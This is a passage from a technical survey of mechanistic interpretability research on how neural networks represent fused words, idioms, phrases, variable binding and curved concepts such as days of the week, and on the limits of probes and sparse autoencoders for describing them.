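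Next, they split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". This gave them a known target, because the model already has an input vector for "cats". At each layer, they compared the activations at "ts" with the input vector of every word in the vocabulary, which amounts to one linear readout per word. In layer 15, the original word scored highest more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words scored highest in at least one layer. When typos caused the split, the correctly spelled word scored highest about 40% of the time at best.

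Rarer words have no input vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the activations at the last token, inserted them into a new prompt as if they were a single word, and asked the model to repeat that word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the word's tokens correctly in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed to repeat the word with activations from any layer, so it may process some words without fusing their tokens.

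The fusion seems to take two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the token before it. That attention then falls by up to 90%, and the MLPs begin to add vectors that match the whole word. To test the role of these vectors, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the last token fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

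This test is partly circular, because the researchers used the same readout to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the damage. A second test avoids that problem by having the model name the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. The model was right 88% of the time with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after the researchers deleted the outputs that matched the country's name. The model apparently needs the reassembled name to look up the capital.

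The researchers also compared the fused vectors with an additive alternative by adding whole words to the model's vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They based the new entries on either the fused vectors or the average of each word's token vectors, and adjusted both with a little training. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new words 40.2% of the time with fused vectors and 11.7% with averages. The gap was smaller for English Wikipedia (17.1% and 7.1%) and biomedical abstracts (18.0% and 12.3%). These results suggest that fusion does more than pool the token vectors, although an average is a crude additive model that ignores even the order of the tokens.

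As a model forms a representation of a whole word, the tokens that make it up become harder to decode. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and nearby ones from the activations of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

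The fragments cannot have disappeared completely, because Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 7B to write out a word's tokens from a single fused vector. The fragments probably no longer have their own directions, and the model derives the spelling from the word's identity. A list of token features would then describe the first few layers well and the middle layers badly.

However, erasure alone does not reliably indicate a stored whole. Feucht and colleagues used a score based on erasure to extract a list of wholes from each model. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, and the list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although some of the others were plausible phrases, such as "gold medalists".

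### Stored phrases

Models might also store common phrases made of ordinary words, as people seem to do. In a 2009 experiment by Kapatsinski and colleagues, listeners responded whenever they heard "up", and they were slower when it came in a very common verb phrase than in a moderately common one. This suggests that "up" is harder to pick out when people have stored the phrase as a unit.

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, looked for a similar effect inside networks. They trained a linear classifier to tell the preposition "up", as in "up the hill", from other words in the same sentences. They then applied it to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". They reasoned that if the model composes a phrase from its words, "up" should look much the same in every phrase. If it instead stores common phrases as wholes, "up" should look less like the preposition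 in more common phrases.

The researchers measured a phrase's frequency by how often it occurred in the training text or a similar collection. They measured its predictability by the odds that "up" followed the verb. If "pick" occurs 1,000 times and "up" follows it 600 times, the odds are 600 to 400. The models were OLMo-3 7B and three smaller ones that the researchers trained on 150 million tokens. They estimate that a college-aged person has encountered more than twice that many words. The table shows the classifier's average score in the final layer and how that score changes when frequency or predictability rises by one standard deviation. A score of zero means even odds.

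| Model | Average score | Frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |
| Small, 125 million parameters | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Small, 350 million parameters | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| Small, 1.3 billion parameters | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |

All the effects are in the expected direction, but "up" remains detectable within the phrase. For a phrase two standard deviations above average on both measures, the predicted score in OLMo is still about 0.8, so the classifier would assign the preposition a probability of nearly 70%.

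An alternative explanation is that "up" means something different in common phrases. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to detect the letters "up" regardless of meaning, including inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency remained in all four models. Predictability still lowered the score in OLMo and the 350-million-parameter model, but had no effect in the smallest model and raised the score in the 1.3-billion-parameter one. In Whisper, a speech recognition model, the part that writes the transcript showed both effects, while the final layer of the part that processes the sound showed neither clearly.

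The frequency effect is fairly consistent, but it is weaker evidence of stored wholes than Houghton and colleagues suggest. In a transformer, the representation of "up" includes information from the words before it even when the model composes the phrase. Each verb could add its own fixed vector to that representation, and the vectors of verbs that often come before "up" might happen to lower the classifier's score. The final layer also helps predict the next word, and the words that tend to follow "up" in "pick up" differ from those that follow it in phrases like "up the hill". Comparing "up" and "down" after the same set of verbs would help test the additive explanation, under which each verb should shift both words' representations by the same amount.

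### Idioms

Idioms are a harder test, because a model that only combined the meanings of their words would get the wrong meaning. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B. By layer 4, the activations at the ends of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. For near-copies of the idiom, such as "That was a slice of cake", the similarity to "That was easy" stayed below about 0.45.

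Gomes then replaced parts of the computation for the idiom with the corresponding parts for a near-copy, to see which ones the figurative meaning depended on. The important exchanges between tokens happened in layers 0 to 2, and the meaning emerged at the last token in layers 3 and 4. This resembles how models fuse word fragments into words. Some attention heads were important for many idioms, but each idiom used its own direction in the comparison that determines what those heads attend to, so no single "idiom" direction could explain them all.

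In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how such early processing affects what a model writes. They gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations such as "old" or "sick" fit the figurative meaning, while "angry" or "mad" fit the literal one. Across 245 idioms, they replaced the attention output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idioms. In layer 1, this lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, it had little or no effect.

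They also copied activations from the important components into a literal paraphrase, such as "He would kick the container". This raised the probability of figurative continuations by 0.17 on average and lowered that of literal ones by 0.29, although the effects varied widely between idioms. Copying from random components changed almost nothing. In the original sentences, Oh and colleagues found that one pathway favoured the figurative reading while a more direct one carried the literal reading to the final prediction, so a model can store an idiom's meaning as a whole and still keep the literal meaning of its parts.

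A study of noun compounds shows that the meanings of the separate words can remain strong in a model's representation of the whole. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Vieira and colleagues (2025) replaced each of 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds with a synonym for the whole compound or with synonyms for its separate words. For example, they replaced "eager beaver" with "hardworking person" or "restless rodent". A model that represents the idiom's meaning should place "eager beaver" closer to "hardworking person".

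On average, the compounds were about equally close to both replacements, and the more idiomatic ones tended to be closer to the word-by-word version. This held for older models that give each word one fixed vector and newer ones that take context into account. The newest model in this comparison was Llama 2 13B, so current models may do better. The researchers also averaged the activations over all of a compound's tokens, usually in the last four layers, which could dilute a meaning that forms at the last token in early layers. But they report similar results for other layers and several other ways of combining tokens.

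The two kinds of result are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The representation of "a piece of cake" can be closer to "easy" than that of "a slice of cake" is, and still be closer to "a slice of cake" than to "easy". It would then contain something specific to the idiom in addition to what its words contribute. Overall similarity mostly reflects the words' contribution, which is larger, even if the idiomatic part determines how the model continues the sentence.

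### Combinations that a model has no reason to store

A model has good reasons to represent words and idioms. Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, provides stranger cases. Computing XOR is the same problem as detecting mismatched eyes and mouths, so a linear readout cannot find the XOR of two features, a and b, from their directions alone.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) tests Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models make XORs linearly readable even for pairs of features whose XOR would have no obvious use. Marks thought this very implausible, partly because N features have roughly 2^N possible XORs, counting those that combine more than two features. A hundred features would give more than 10^30, far too many for a model to compute and store individually. Marks ran experiments to refute the suggestion,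 but the results supported it.

One explanation Marks considers is that XORs become readable by accident. A small curve in a unit's response is enough. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, both have directions of their own, and a third unit adds them together but saturates slightly:

| a | b | Third unit, r | 20r − 19a − 19b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

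The weighted sum in the last column equals the XOR exactly, even though nothing in the network computed XOR for a purpose. The readout amplified an interaction of 0.1 and would amplify noise by the same factor, so an error of 0.01 in the third unit would become an error of 0.2.

A comment on Marks's post suggests that superposition could produce such interactions. When features share units, a unit that contributes to two of them is closer to saturation when both are active. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found readable XORs in a toy model of a network that computes the "and" of many pairs of features. Reading out an XOR required weights with an L2 norm about 2.4 times that of the weights for a single feature.

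The size of the weights matters for a problem Marks raised. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for true statements using only sentences without "not". In these sentences, "true" and "either true or negated, but not both" always have the same value, so the probe could learn either. If it learned the second, it would be wrong about every sentence containing "not". Standard training methods penalise large weights, so they would probably favour "true", the simpler feature. This may explain why probes often generalise despite the readable XORs.

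If a probe can read the XOR of two features from a layer, the features interact in or before that layer, but this does not show that the model uses the combination. A probe may also succeed by reading something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that tells nouns from verbs, which may rely on recognizing particular words even if the model has no general representation of "noun".

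*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared what a probe reads from a model's activations with what the model uses to answer. It took a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder atoms. It ranked the atoms by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing atoms that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of atoms that ranked highly only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only atoms mainly affected the probe's own output.

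The experiments that deleted country names and idioms are stronger evidence by this standard than the classifier scores for "up", because the deletions changed the models' output.

### Who bit whom

Suppose a model summarises a sentence by adding one vector per word. The summary would be a "bag of features", identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Tensor product representations, an older idea from cognitive science, avoid this by multiplying each word, called the filler, by its role before adding:

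h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here h is the summary, each f is a vector for a word, and each r is a vector for a role. The symbol ⊗ means that every number in the first vector is multiplied by every number in the second. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the summaries are:

| Sentence | Dog × subject | Dog × object | Man × subject | Man × object |
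|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The man bit the dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A readout uses only the two subject columns to determine who did the biting. These columns contain (1, 0), the vector for "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second.

The multiplication joins each word to its role, but the words do not interact, so "dog as subject" adds the same vector no matter who is bitten. The summary is therefore configural but not holistic, much like the detectors tied to places in the wolf and elephant example. A sparse autoencoder could describe the summary accurately with one atom for each pair of word and role, but those atoms would not show that "dog as subject" and "dog as object" share the same vector for "dog".

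Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted it, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations at the full stop, where models tend to collect the content of a sentence. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and more than 90% in three models designed to summarise text as vectors. The remaining variation in the language models could include interactions between the words or information unrelated to the sentence's content.

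Zhang and McCoy then tested whether the structure affects behaviour. Given a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", the model had to complete the passive version, which ends in "linguist". Copying activations from a sentence about a linguist into one about an actor can change the answer. They used the formula to calculate the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", and applied that difference instead of copying the activations. The effects across layers and positions were almost identical to those of ordinary copying, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three models.

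This is good evidence that a word in a role has a direction that the model uses, but weaker evidence that the roles share their word vectors. In these tests, the fitted formula gave each word a vector of 128 numbers. Because there were only 82 words, the formula could have assigned an unrelated direction to every pair of word and role. A better test is to leave some pairs out of the fitting and use the formula to predict them from the same words in other roles. In an exploratory experiment of this kind, Zhang and McCoy found that the formula generalised to the missing pairs.

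### Binding across positions

A model can spread a sentence's information over several vectors, because each token keeps its own position. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models keep track of pairs spread over several positions. The models read texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand. They were then asked which city one of the two people lived in. To answer, a model must bind each person to the right country.

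They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each name and country. "Alice" and "France" get the first tag, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get the second:

activation at "France" = vector for France + first country tag

Names and countries are tagged with different vectors, but each name's tag corresponds to a country's tag. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's tag.

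Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags in LLaMA 30B. Before the swap, the model was right at least 99% of the time. After they swapped the tags on the countries, accuracy fell to 0% for questions about the first person and 3% for questions about the second, as expected if the model now connected Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names had a similar effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

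The tags were not specific to one kind of text. In a task with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the original tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from a task with longer answers. Guessing would give about 33%. The researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method instead of binding IDs.

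*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that mainly encode the order in which names and attributes appear, and showed that changing activations along them changes the binding. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that changing the position codes of the names and countries hardly affected the answers, because a model can compute which pair came first and store that in its activations. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that order works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a list but is unreliable in the middle. The models also used the identity of the paired word and a signal that points directly to the answer.

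Each tag is a direction, but the binding is a relation between two positions. The activations of all four words would add up to the same total whether Alice was paired with France or with Thailand, because the total contains the same words and tags either way. To find the pair, the model has to compare the tags. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads do this, since an attention score multiplies readings from two positions.

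A direction at one position can capture the identity of a fused word, the figurative meaning of an idiom or the subject of a sentence, because the model has already combined the necessary information there. But there may be no direction for "Bob lives in Thailand" at any position before the model answers the question about Bob. A complete list of the words and tags would explain the answer only if it also included the rule for matching them.

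## Tests of neurons and learned dictionaries as descriptions of whole patterns

A direction for "elephant" helps a researcher only if some method can find it and a person can tell what it represents. Researchers have compared single units with learned directions on both criteria, starting with whether people can recognise what activates them.

### Human judgements of units and directions

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's units with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each unit or component, 22 people saw two rows of images, one in order and one shuffled, and chose the row that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they chose correctly more often on average for components than for units. In one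 late layer, it took 42 components to account for 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 2,782 units. Principal components by definition capture the most variation in the fewest directions, so fewer of them were bound to be needed, but such a large gap means that many of the layer's units vary together.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with a score for how similar a direction's five most activating images are. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than both single units and the atoms of a sparse autoencoder. Their automated judgements agreed with people's mainly in early layers, so they did not apply the score to later layers.

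In the largest of these comparisons, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images between the two sets. The participant had to pick the new image that shared a pattern with the first nine.

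The researchers tested 80 units in each network and paired each unit with a direction. To choose the direction, they took the 300 images that most activated the unit and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations to those images as sums of ten directions. They paired the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw only units or only directions.

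| Experiment | Network | Single units | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, they recognised it on 52% of trials with units and 70% with directions in Experiment II.

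In Experiment I, participants could sometimes find the answer by category. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example, they could choose the new image without a monkey. To prevent this, the researchers took the contrasting images in Experiments II and III from the same categories as the activating ones, or from closely related categories. After looking through the trials, they judged that this had only partly solved the problem.

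The directions were easier to recognise in later layers, while the trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant. The directions also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did, so they were relevant to the networks as well as clear to people. However, each direction came from images that one unit responded to, and Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries trained on a layer's full range of activations to future work.

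ResNet-50's directions were easier to recognise than VGG-16's, but its units were not. Its directions were also spread over more units. Colin and colleagues first described this as a sign of greater superposition, but in the journal version's abstract they say only that the representations are "potentially more superposed". The caution is justified, because a direction that represents a combination of parts could also be spread over many units.

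### Does a direction need the arrangement?

Suppose all nine activating images show dogs' faces. People will recognise dogs' faces, but the direction might respond to a wet nose wherever it appears. In ordinary photographs, a dog's nose nearly always appears with the rest of the face in the usual places, so people cannot tell from the images whether the direction detects noses or faces. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) raises a similar concern, noting that explaining atoms by their most activating images works only when a feature has a definite location in the image.

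A scrambling test would give a clearer answer. A researcher would cut the images that most activate the direction into squares, shuffle the squares, and measure the response again. If the response fell from 10 to 9, the direction would mostly be detecting local parts. If the response fell to 1, the direction might depend on the arrangement, although cutting also breaks outlines and creates new edges. Pictures like the wolf and the elephant reduce that problem because the same pieces make a sensible picture in both arrangements. If a direction responded strongly to the elephants and weakly to the wolves over many such pairs, it would carry configural information.

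The researcher would need to vary the parts separately to find out whether they interact, but a sparse autoencoder can make the results misleading. Suppose the eyes and the mouth each add 2 to the weighted sum that an atom's encoder computes, and the encoder's constant is −3.

| Picture | Weighted sum | Atom's activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes only | −1 | 0 |
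| Mouth only | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | −3 | 0 |

The atom responds only when both parts are present, so it looks holistic, but the layer's activations are just the sum of the parts' contributions. The interaction comes from the autoencoder's ReLU, not from the network. A fair test would therefore use the weighted sums before the ReLU is applied.

No study found for this report has run a learned dictionary on scrambled objects, composite faces or pictures like the wolf and the elephant, although one may exist. DINOv2 would be a good network to start with, since its CSS is 61% and researchers already train sparse autoencoders on it. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026), for instance, uses one to identify physical traits in pictures of specimens. Its atoms need to pick out recognisable traits, which they could do without depending on the layout of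 the whole animal.

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) describes a design that trains one dictionary on individual patches and another on the whole image, and approximates each whole-image atom as a combination of a few patch atoms pooled over the image. Pooling discards where each patch atom was active, so with simple part detectors the approximation could not distinguish the wolf from the elephant. It might still succeed in a late layer, where patches contain information from distant parts of the picture, but labelling a patch atom "ear" would then leave out what it encodes about the arrangement of parts.

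### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts spread over several directions because their values have an order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B texts that differed mainly in one quantity and examined the activations at the last token in layer 19. The days of the week lay around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Years formed a helix, and colours formed a curved surface on which hue ran in a circle. A curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space along which a concept's values lie is called a manifold.

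These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved the activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, probability shifted smoothly from one corresponding word to the other, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with Monday at 0° and each later day a seventh of a turn further round. Two perpendicular directions are enough to read off any day, because they give its horizontal and vertical position. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU needs more than two atoms to rebuild all seven days, because it can use only non-negative amounts of each atom. With two atoms, it can reach only the wedge between them, which is less than half of the plane.

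Three atoms, 120° apart, can reach every point:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Tuesday is at 51.4°, so it is 1.07 times the first atom plus 0.90 times the second. (Two atoms would be enough if the autoencoder's constants shifted the origin outside the circle, but the same constants apply to every text, including those that mention no day.) Alternatively, the autoencoder could have seven atoms, each pointing at a different day.

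| Dictionary | Atoms active per day, on average | Total activation per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three atoms | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Seven atoms | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly. Training also penalises either the number of active atoms or their total activation, so an autoencoder with spare atoms will tend to learn seven atoms for the days.

Each dictionary has a flaw as an explanation. With three atoms, an activation of 1.07 on the first atom fits both Tuesday and Sunday, and only the other two atoms distinguish them. This violates Elhage and colleagues' requirement that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of other features. With seven atoms, every atom has a clear label, but the labels leave out the order of the days. A calculation such as "three days later" could be a single rotation of the circle, whereas a list of day atoms would need seven rules.

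A circular arrangement of days is relevant here because an accurate list with one concept per atom can still miss how the concepts are organised. It is not evidence of holistic processing, since a single word can be enough to identify the day.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues turn this example into a general model, the additive mixture of manifolds. The activations x are a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold:

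x = m₁ + m₂ + …

For a text about a hot Tuesday, m₁ might be a point on the circle of days and m₂ a point on the curve for temperature. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the model to prove things, without claiming that real networks satisfy it. The model still adds concepts together, so it covers curved concepts but not interactions between them.

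Let k be the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains a manifold, which is 2 for a circle. A dictionary captures the manifold, to a precision ε, if there is one fixed group S of at most k atoms such that, for every point m on the manifold,

‖m − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over the atoms i in S)‖ ≤ ε

Here dᵢ is atom i and fᵢ is its activation. The same small group of atoms must work everywhere on the manifold. The circle example uses three atoms, one more than this definition allows, because k does not account for the rule that activations cannot be negative.

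A theorem guarantees capture if the dictionary contains k atoms that span the manifold's flat space, no two atoms in the dictionary overlap too much, and the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold accurately. The capture error is then at most proportional to the reconstruction error. The overlap between two atoms is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, and it must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is a third for a circle and a seventh for a shape that needs four dimensions. Atoms 120° apart have an overlap of a half, so the three-atom dictionary fails this condition too. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that selects atoms one after another, while a real encoder computes all the activations in a single step.

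When a dictionary does not capture a manifold, it can represent it in two other ways.

| Outcome | Number of atoms | Activity along the manifold | Relation between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The same atoms stay active in changing amounts | Active together |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One atom takes over from another | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several atoms cover each region, in overlapping groups | Mixed |

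The seven atoms for the days of the week are an example of shattering. Dilution would be twenty atoms covering the week, with several active for each day and many active for more than one day.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 manifolds from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and checked how well the best k atoms alone could rebuild each manifold.

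As the number of active atoms rose, the autoencoders went from shattering to capture and then to dilution. Capture peaked at about four active atoms, which is surprisingly few because four of these shapes take up between ten and eleven dimensions on average. The other test, which grouped atoms by when they were active, gave its clearest results with 8 to 16 active atoms. There seems to be a best level of sparsity, but its exact value depends on the measure.

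For the real model, the researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. None captured the manifolds compactly. Adding atoms to the group for a manifold kept improving the reconstruction well beyond k atoms, as expected from dilution. On the helix of years, many autoencoders had some atoms for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Each of these atoms is easy to label, but identifying a year takes several of them.

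To find out which atoms belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each atom was on or off, and fitted an Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets. It gives every pair of atoms a coupling, which is positive if the two are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two atoms describe the same manifold.

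They tried this on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is, but the similarity of the atoms' directions did not. This is consistent with shattering and capture, since atoms for the same manifold can point in quite different directions. When they applied the method to a full dictionary without specifying what to look for, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

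Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders preserve the geometry, but that inspecting one atom at a time does not reveal it. They regard grouping the atoms afterwards as an unreliable workaround, because many atoms contribute to more than one manifold. Their evidence that the geometry survives is good for the nine concepts they tested. But they tested only one layer of one model and chose concepts that vary continuously or have a natural order, so the results do not show how much of the model's other knowledge has this form.

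In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) instead look for the groups first, dividing a layer's activation space into perpendicular subspaces, each with several dimensions. They reason that one subspace can hold all the values of a variable when those values exclude each other, as the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob. Their method rotates the space until activations lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbours within each subspace.

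They tested the resulting subspaces on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified circuits for particular tasks. They changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token, and copied the activations of one subspace at a time to see which ones carried the effect. On a scale where 0 means the effect was spread evenly across subspaces and values near 1 mean one subspace carried nearly all of it, the method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random division. A subspace can therefore match a variable the model uses better than a direction can, and listing subspaces is still a form of decomposition.

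### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If an autoencoder recovered a network's true features, training it again should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. In autoencoders with 131,000 atoms, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the atoms were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

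Two dictionaries can have no matching atoms even when both describe a concept perfectly. Suppose a concept varies continuously around a circle, like the time of day, and an autoencoder describes it with three atoms 120° apart. Rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Researchers often count two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows them to be up to about 46° apart. The nearest atoms in two randomly rotated dictionaries can be anywhere from 0° to 60° apart, so in about a quarter of cases none of the three would match.

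Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most atoms reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

Removing the stable atoms, those that reappeared, damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable atoms. The test removed more unstable atoms because they are active less often. The unstable atoms mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Automatic explanations of stable atoms mentioned phrases 32% of the time, compared with 4% for unstable ones. Dictionaries therefore seem to reliably recover at least some patterns longer than a word, though an explanation that mentions a phrase does not show that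 the words in the phrase interact.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. They suggest that different runs often divide a shared region differently, as in the circle example. But this region effectively spanned about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Finding such a large region in every run is much weaker evidence than finding the same circle, and it doesn't show which small groups of atoms belong together.

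Some of the instability is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new autoencoder, which reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. They also cite work by Fel and others that makes dictionaries more stable by tying atoms to typical examples in the data.

### Products of atoms

Groups of atoms can describe a curved concept, but an ordinary decoder still adds them up. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let atoms interact by adding products of their activations to the decoder:

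x̂ = c + Σ fᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first two terms are the usual constant and sum of atoms. The vector bᵢⱼ is what the pair of atoms i and j adds when both are active, and gᵢⱼₖ is what the triple i, j and k adds when all three are. The learned weights λ₂ and λ₃ control the strength of the pair and triple terms. If both weights are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. With 16,384 atoms there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn separately, so PolySAE builds all their vectors from a small set of shared components, typically 64. For GPT-2 Small, the autoencoder is then only about 3% larger than an ordinary one.

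The main example in the PolySAE paper is "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder can give the company its own atom, which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can add the atoms for those two words, which doesn't produce the name of a company. PolySAE can add the two atoms and a third vector for their combination.

Koromilas and colleagues say that this lets PolySAE distinguish a real combination from two features that occur together, but the formula alone cannot do that. If "star" and "coffee" had the same activations in a text about a film star drinking coffee as in a text where they form a real combination, their product and the reconstruction would also be the same. The encoder would have to learn to activate the two atoms differently in the two cases.

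The researchers compared PolySAE with three kinds of ordinary autoencoder on four language models. To test how well single atoms matched human categories, they chose the atom that differed most between two groups of texts, such as reviews with different sentiments, and used it to classify new texts. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, averaged over the three kinds of autoencoder.

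| Model | Ordinary decoder | With products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it is smallest for the largest model. Reconstruction did not improve, as the error with products was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. If products of atoms made up a large part of what ordinary dictionaries miss, adding them should have reduced the error noticeably. Adding products seems to make single atoms easier to use as labels, perhaps because the products absorb some of the variation between contexts.

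Some of the learned combinations are easy to interpret. "Genetic" with "mod" corresponds to genetically modified organisms, and a three-way term joins the ending "-ing" with atoms for the stock market and investment. To see how common such cases are, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction. It gave 12% of the pairs it rated a score above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the combined meaning of their parts.

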